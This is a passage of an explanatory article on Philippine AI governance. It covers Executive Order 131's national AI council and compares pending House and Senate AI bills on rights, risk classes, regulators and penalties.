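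Valenzuela, who did not oppose legislation, asked Congress to consider whether one general AI law would work better than separate laws for fields such as health, education and energy. He also recommended using internationally accepted definitions so that Philippine rules would fit those of the country's main trading partners. House Bill 7396 uses its own definition, which does not meet that standard.

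A council is quick to create, and its members can draw on the staff and legal powers of their own departments. According to Fulcrum, the government already lacks technical experts, and AIDA would have to compete with those departments for them. But a council doesn't solve the shortage either, and as a coordinator it can do little about a harmful use of AI that none of its members has the power to stop. Barbers's argument for a regulator is strongest in such cases.

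### Executive Order 131

Marcos eventually chose a council. DEPDev had been drafting a national AI governance framework, and earlier in 2026 its undersecretary, Rosemarie Edillon, told an innovation conference that the department would finish it in about two months. She promised a "human-centered and rights-based approach". DEPDev's secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, hoped the framework would help the country catch up with its neighbors, according to *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout* (2026). The Philippines scored 0.28 out of 1 in the OECD's 2025 index of digital government, against a Southeast Asian average of 0.37.

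Marcos signed Executive Order 131 on 12 November 2026, later than Edillon had planned and 21 months after Valenzuela's report. Europa Press's *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026) dates the order to Saturday, 14 November, which was probably the day the government announced it.

The order adopts the framework and creates an inter-agency council, which sits under the Executive Secretary and reports directly to the President. According to Newsbytes.PH, the council's main duty is to coordinate how the government carries out the framework. *Marcos creates national AI council, adopts governance framework* (Daguno-Bersamina, 2026) uses the slightly stronger word "oversee" rather than "coordinate".

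The framework has four areas:

- ethics and principles
- standards and assurance (ways to check that AI systems meet the standards)
- a risk-based policy toolkit
- enabling resources

It also gives direction on AI policy, coordination between regulators, the development of institutions and the training of staff. Much of this overlaps with AIDA's planned work on strategy and standards. The two bodies differ in what they could require private companies to do.

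| | AIDA, as in House Bill 73 | National AI Council |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute, if Congress passes one | An executive order, which a later president can revoke |
| Place in government | Under the Office of the President | Reports directly to the President |
| Leadership | A board with a DOST official as chair, and a full-time executive director | The Executive Secretary, with the DEPDev secretary as vice chair |
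| Policy | Writes a national AI strategy | Coordinates work on the national framework |
| Standards | Sets standards for developers and users, and investigates violations | Can guide departments, but needs a statute to bind private companies |
| Licensing | Registers developers and deployers | No general AI license, because no statute provides for one |
| Penalties | Administrative penalties, plus those in existing laws | Cannot create new ones |
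| Money | Unspecified funds from the government | Only money that Congress has already appropriated |

The council has one advantage over AIDA. The Executive Secretary speaks for the President and can settle a dispute between DTI, DICT and DOST, which the mid-level official in charge of AIDA's board would find difficult. Leadership by the Executive Secretary may also be better than the DOST leadership Valenzuela preferred, because DOST is one of the rivals. But the Executive Secretary must also handle the rest of the government's business, while AIDA would have had a full-time director.

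The council can still affect companies indirectly. Agencies such as the National Privacy Commission and the central bank could use their existing powers to apply the framework in their fields. Departments could also require AI suppliers to meet the framework's standards as a condition of government contracts. But a private developer that handles no personal data, sells nothing to the government and works outside a regulated industry would have no new duties under the order.

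## The case for rights, risk classes and penalties: the other House and Senate bills

A third group of legislators argues that people need protections they can enforce, whichever agency is in charge. A regulator chooses which cases to pursue and may never get to the case of someone who lost a job or a loan because of a faulty AI system. These legislators want to give that person rights, such as the right to an explanation and to a human review, and to punish companies that ignore those rights.

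Representative Raymond Adrian Salceda argued in the explanatory note to his bill, published as Policy Observatory's *HB-00057* (2025), that the country's privacy and cybercrime laws were not designed for autonomous decisions, opaque algorithms or AI-generated content. Representative Migz Villafuerte, who chairs the House Committee on Information and Communications Technology, has stressed deepfakes that deceive the public, according to Manila Bulletin's *Bill of rights law needed as Philippines moves deeper into AI sphere* (2026).

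Ferrer and Tupaz support the rights in these bills but warn that the Philippines has many well-written laws that nobody enforces. They call the AI bills "rich in rights but poor in mechanisms". The bills vary widely, though, in how they turn rights into duties and penalties.

### The bills of the 19th Congress

Keith Micah Tan of Quezon province filed House Bill 7913, the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation Act, on 2 May 2023 (Digital Policy Alert, *Introduced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation Act (HB 7913) including user/subject rights*). The bill would have set principles for AI, given users rights and created a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence under DOST. GMA News' *Congress urged to pass national AI policy* describes the council as a policy-making and advisory body of experts. Tan also filed House Bill 7983, which defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence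 in machines.

Juan Carlos "Arjo" Atayde of Quezon City filed House Bill 9448, the Protection of Labor Against Artificial Intelligence Automation Act, on 7 November 2023. The bill would have prohibited companies from using AI or automation to displace workers. Atayde wanted to regulate workplace AI, protect job security and make it policy to favor technology that helps workers over technology that replaces them, according to Cebu Daily News' *House bill seeks to regulate use of AI in workplace*.

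In the Senate, Jinggoy Estrada proposed an AI training program for government workers, led by DICT and updated at least every two years (Estrada (2025), in *S. No. 2930*). All these bills lapsed in June 2025.

### House Bill 13: five rights and a board that must agree

On 30 June 2025, then-Speaker Martin Romualdez filed House Bill 13 with Andrew Julian Romualdez and Jude Acidre. According to the explanatory note in Policy Observatory's *HB-00013* (2025), Tan and Atayde filed the bill in the previous Congress. The bill's strategy chapter repeats tasks from DTI's 2021 roadmap.

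The bill gives every Filipino five rights:

- protection from unsafe and ineffective AI systems, including testing before release
- freedom from algorithmic discrimination
- privacy
- plain-language notice that an AI system is in use, and an explanation of its results
- a remedy, including a human alternative "where appropriate" and a way to appeal

The wording closely follows the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022 as non-binding guidance. The list of protected characteristics keeps the phrase "related medical conditions" but omits "pregnancy, childbirth", the words it refers to in the American text.

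An advisory council under DICT would write a governance framework and a code of ethics. An Artificial Intelligence Board would handle enforcement. Its members would be the heads of DICT, DOST, DTI, the intellectual property office, the privacy commission and the National Intelligence Coordinating Agency. The board could issue subpoenas, inspect companies, appoint auditors to examine algorithms and impose fines. But the bill requires the board to act unanimously, so a single member could block any of these actions.

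The penalties are also poorly matched to the rights. Prison terms of six months to six years apply only to a short list of prohibited uses, including lethal autonomous weapons, harmful manipulation, social scoring and practices that undermine privacy rights. Privacy is the only one of the five rights on that list, so violating one of the other four isn't a crime in itself. The board could impose a fine, but the bill doesn't set an amount.

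The definition of social scoring is also odd, since it covers rating a person's influence from followers, friends and posts on networks such as Twitter and Facebook. A marketing firm that ranks influencers might therefore break the law. The definition would not cover a government score based on unpaid bills.

No section of the bill prohibits employers from making decisions based solely on AI outputs, although the explanatory note describes such a ban. The bill would give workers who lose their jobs to AI separation pay of at least one month's salary for each year of service, but the Labor Code already gives private employees this when a labor-saving device replaces them. The bill's main additions are coverage of government employees and a program to help displaced workers find new jobs.

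### House Bill 57: duties and fines for each sector

Salceda filed House Bill 57, the National Artificial Intelligence Code, on the same day as House Bill 13. It lists eight rights. Most resemble the five in House Bill 13, but one, the "right to non-obsolescence", entitles workers displaced by AI to retraining and employment protections. Another entitles citizens to be consulted on AI policy.

The bill's main strength is that it attaches duties to particular uses. A hospital would need certification from the health department before using AI for diagnosis, and a licensed professional would have to oversee the system continuously. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers would have to tell them, audit the system for bias and let them appeal. Media companies would have to label AI-generated content.

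A new Bureau of Artificial Intelligence Systems inside DICT would decide which systems are high-risk, based on factors such as their effect on fundamental rights, their use for profiling and the number of people affected. High-risk systems would have to be registered, reviewed before use and audited continuously. Deploying one without these steps could bring a fine of up to P5 million per violation, and failing to disclose the use of AI could bring a fine of up to P2 million. Some prohibited practices, including social scoring and deepfake impersonation without consent, would carry six months to six years in prison, a fine of up to P10 million, or both. People whose rights a company violated could also sue for damages.

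However, the bureau would not be independent. The DICT secretary would appoint its director and control its enforcement decisions, even though the bureau would also regulate government AI systems, including the DICT's own.

### House Bills 2827 and 3195

Villafuerte filed House Bill 2827 with Luigi Villafuerte, Tsuyoshi Horibata and Terry Ridon. Ferrer and Tupaz list the same five rights for this bill and House Bill 3195. These rights match those in House Bill 13. Manila Bulletin adds a sixth for House Bill 2827, the right to appeal or contest AI's effects, which House Bill 13 includes under remedy.

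Luigi Villafuerte said the bill also creates oversight bodies and supports NAIS-PH, DOST's national strategy, according to Manila Bulletin (2026). The sponsors argue that a statute would help ensure the government carries out that strategy responsibly.

### Senate Bill 25 and superintelligence

Senator Pia Cayetano filed Senate Bill 25, the Artificial Intelligence Regulation Act, on 2 July 2025. The bill would create a National AI Commission under DOST with original and exclusive jurisdiction over AI matters, according to ABS-CBN's *Pia Cayetano files bill to regulate AI, create 'National AI Commission'*. The commission could also hear cases and impose administrative sanctions, according to NewsWatch Plus' *Bill seeks to regulate AI in PH*.

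The commission would classify each registered system as high, moderate or low risk. High-risk systems would need an algorithmic impact assessment, a data privacy review and a "sustainability screening" before anyone could use them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Act (AIRA/SBN-25) including authorisation of goods or services*. Rating every registered system would be a lot of work for a new agency, especially if most turned out to be harmless.

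The bill expressly covers artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which would surpass them. Cayetano wrote that a poorly secured superintelligence might gain access to critical infrastructure or even nuclear weapons and threaten humanity's existence. Few arguments for the Philippine bills go beyond present harms. The bill applies to those who develop, deploy, use or operate AI in the Philippines, while the leading developers are in the United States and China. The commission might be able to restrict the use of a superintelligence within the country, but it would have little influence over whether a foreign company built one.

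The penalties are heavier than in the House bills. *Bill that seeks to regulate use of artificial intelligence filed in Senate* gives these ranges, with a court able to impose the fine, the prison term or both:

- **Unregistered systems:** P500,000 to P5 million, or six months to three years
- **Disinformation, mass manipulation of opinion or unlawful surveillance using AI:** P1 million to P5 million, or three to ten years
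- **Fraud, other crimes or serious harm using AI:** P2 million to P10 million, or six to 12 years

### The bills compared

| Bill | Sponsors and filing date | Main duties, enforcing body and penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Bills 7913 and 7983 | Tan; 2023 (7913 on 2 May) | 7913: AI principles and user rights, with an advisory council under DOST | Lapsed in June 2025 |
| House Bill 9448 | Atayde; 7 November 2023 | Limits on AI at work; no use of AI or automation to displace workers | Lapsed in June 2025 |
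| Senate Bill 2930 | Estrada; 22 January 2025 | AI training for government workers, led by DICT | Lapsed in June 2025 |
| House Bill 13 | M. Romualdez, A. J. Romualdez and Acidre; 30 June 2025 | Five rights; an AI Board of six agencies; up to six years in prison for prohibited uses | Pending since 29 July 2025 |
| House Bill 57 | Salceda; 30 June 2025 | Eight rights, a high-risk class and duties by sector; a bureau in DICT; fines of up to P10 million and up to six years in prison | Pending since 29 July 2025 |
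| House Bills 2827 and 3195 | 2827: M. Villafuerte, L. Villafuerte, Horibata and Ridon; 20th Congress | Five rights; 2827 also creates oversight bodies | Pending in the House |
| Senate Bill 25 | Cayetano; 2 July 2025 | Registration and three risk classes; a commission under DOST; fines of up to P10 million and up to 12 years in prison | Under deliberation in the Senate |

### Example: screening job applicants

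Suppose an outsourcing company in Manila buys an American AI tool to rank 5,000 applicants for call center jobs, and its recruiters interview only the top 500.

Under House Bill 57, the company would have to tell applicants that it uses AI, assess the tool for fairness, reduce any bias it finds and keep the records for inspection. A rejected applicant could ask an authorized person to review the decision.

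Employment isn't among the critical sectors the bill names, but the tool profiles people, so the bureau would probably class it as high-risk. The company would then need to register it and describe the model's architecture and training data. It might not be able to provide that information, because the American vendor holds it and may consider it a trade secret. If the company used the tool anyway, it could face a fine of up to P5 million, though the bureau could give a first-time violator time to comply if nobody had suffered substantial harm.

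House Bill 13 would require the same company to give its employees a written policy on using AI at work. Under the bill of rights, the company would have to give applicants notice in plain language, test for discrimination, and offer a human alternative where appropriate. It wouldn't have to register the tool, but the board would keep a public database of AI companies.

If the tool unfairly rejected women over 40, for example, House Bill 13 would leave the consequences very uncertain. The board could impose a fine by unanimous vote, but the bill doesn't specify the amount. A prosecutor could also argue that the tool had caused "unnecessary, unjustifiable and indiscriminate" damage, which is a crime under the bill, and the directors responsible could go to prison. House Bill 57 is more useful to both sides, since the company can estimate what a violation would cost and the applicant has an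 express right to sue.

### Criticism of the definitions

In an essay republished by the University of the Philippines (UP) College of Law, UP assistant professor Emerson Bañez criticized the definitions in two of the earlier bills. House Bill 7983 described AI as machines "programmed to think like humans and mimic their actions". Bañez objected that modern AI gets its human-like behavior from huge amounts of human-generated training data as well as from programming.

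House Bill 9448 had a bigger problem because it also covered automation, which it defined as using machinery to perform tasks "with minimal human intervention". Bañez pointed out that this definition includes washing machines. Businesses might have had to account for jobs lost to anything with an integrated circuit.

He put only part of the blame on Congress, since industry hype and changing research priorities had already made the term's meaning unclear. A broad definition also does less damage if the strict rules apply only to high-risk systems. House Bill 57 could cover a spreadsheet that forecasts sales, but the spreadsheet would probably never need a review. House Bill 13 is harder to defend because it repeats the definition from House Bill 7983 word for word and has no risk classes to limit the effect.

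Bañez also thought the bills neglected who profits from the data used to train AI, and he suggested that Congress fund a public alternative to corporate systems. House Bill 57 would partly do this through public computing facilities and grants for models in Philippine languages, but it doesn't require companies to pay for training data.

### One "mother bill" or several amendments

The Commission on Human Rights' *Position Paper on House Bills Promoting the Development and Regulation* recommends combining all AI legislation into one "mother bill". The commission wants this bill to require advance human rights impact assessments, registration, continuous work against bias and an independent oversight body. A single law would at least spare companies from following several definitions of AI and dealing with several new regulators.

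By contrast, Ligot (2025), a data ethicist who had urged Congress in 2024 to act fast on AI crime, would rather amend existing laws. He points to the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, which tried to cover every online offense at once. The act created overlaps and ambiguities, and people have used its online libel provisions against journalists and critics.

The warning applies especially to Senate Bill 25, whose penalty of up to ten years for AI disinformation could be abused in a similar way. A 2024 deepfake bill described by The Manila Times is an example of Ligot's preferred method. It would have treated deepfakes as a means of committing existing offenses, such as cyber fraud and gender-based sexual harassment, and raised the penalties by one degree. This method works well for crimes that AI makes easier, but it is less suited to risk classes, which have to work the same way for jobs,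 loans and medicine.

Tupaz and colleagues also doubt that the country needs a single comprehensive law, citing Japan's lighter approach. They think trained staff and coordination between agencies matter more. But even well-staffed agencies can act only where the law gives them the power to.

### Regulating an AI economy the country lacks

In June 2026, Ferrer argued that Congress was copying the European Union's AI Act for a country that mostly uses AI made elsewhere. Many House bills focus on companies that develop AI, and some have special rules for models trained with more than about 10²⁵ computing operations. The Philippines has no developers of such models and may have no power over foreign ones.

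Ferrer gives the example of a Philippine lending platform that builds a credit-scoring system, supplies it to banks and uses it on borrowers. The platform is a provider, a deployer and a user at once, so the bills' categories don't fit it well. Ferrer would tie duties to what a company does at each point. The platform would have to disclose its use of AI when it scores a borrower, accept an audit when it supplies a bank, and explain its decision when it refuses a loan. Existing agencies would enforce these duties in their own fields. For example, the central bank would cover lending, and the labor department would cover the use of algorithms to manage workers.

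The objection is strong against rules for frontier models but weaker against House Bill 57, which would require a financial institution to disclose its use of AI and hear appeals even if it didn't build the system. A borrower therefore wouldn't need to pursue a developer in Shanghai. Ferrer also criticizes the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence as merely advisory. The council would be advisory, but House Bill 13 would add a separate board with power to enforce the law.

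Representative Javier Miguel Benitez, who leads the House's work on a merged bill, told business leaders on 30 June that his team had compared foreign frameworks without copying them. He argued that a credible AI law would help Philippine companies, The Manila Times reported.

### The House's substitute bill

Benitez's technical working group has merged 26 bills, three resolutions and a privilege speech into one substitute bill, the AI Development and Regulation Act. By June 2026, legislators had filed about 40 AI bills in the House and seven in the Senate, according to Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026).

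On 26 May 2026, a UP policy program held a forum on the proposal, with 120 people online and 18 in the room. *Shaping the Blueprint* (Florano, Marfil and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of 14 polls with the draft. Of 49 respondents, 82% wanted a framework law that left the details to agencies. Of 35 respondents, 86% wanted the law to define a right to explanation, and 24 of 26 wanted prison as a possible penalty. The polls are a poor guide to public opinion because the groups were small and the respondents had chosen to attend a forum on AI law.

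The draft would create a Philippine AI Commission, attached to DICT for its budget and administration but free to make its own regulatory decisions. DICT, DOST and 15 other agencies would advise it. The draft has four risk classes:

- **Prohibited:** banned uses, which include AI-generated abuse imagery and vote manipulation
- **High risk:** full registration and an assessment of whether the system meets the rules
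- **Limited risk:** a simple notification
- **Minimal risk:** no registration

The draft presumes that AI is high-risk when used in employment, biometrics, finance, education, elections, healthcare and some other fields. The outsourcing company in the example would therefore have to register its tool, and rejected applicants could contest the result, get a human review and demand an explanation a layperson would understand. The draft would divide responsibility among developers, deployers and other operators according to their role in the supply chain, which partly answers Ferrer's criticism.

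Fines would run from P100,000 to P10 million and prison terms from six months to 12 years. Companies that can document that they followed recognized standards would get some protection. Using AI to commit or conceal a crime would carry the same range of penalties as in Senate Bill 25. A joint committee of Congress would monitor the law for five years.

The commission would also have to meet readiness requirements before it could use its powers. This would keep an unprepared regulator from issuing licenses or fines, but it could delay protection for years if Congress underfunded the commission. The initial funding would come from DICT's existing budget, although DICT told the House in 2024 that it already needed more money for AI.

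Florano and colleagues recommend reconsidering the link to DICT because, they write, more participants favored DOST as both the parent department and the source of funds. Their figures support this only for funding. DICT led DOST as the preferred parent department by one vote, 39% to 35% of 23 respondents. More seriously, the draft doesn't settle whether cities and provinces may pass stricter AI rules. Forum participants split 15 to 15 between overriding all local rules and leaving local governments some discretion.

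Florano presented these findings at the working group's second meeting on 13 July 2026, according to UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives*. That meeting is the latest recorded step in the House, where the substitute still needs committee approval and two floor votes. Senate Bill 25 is still under deliberation, and neither chamber had passed a general AI law by December 2026.
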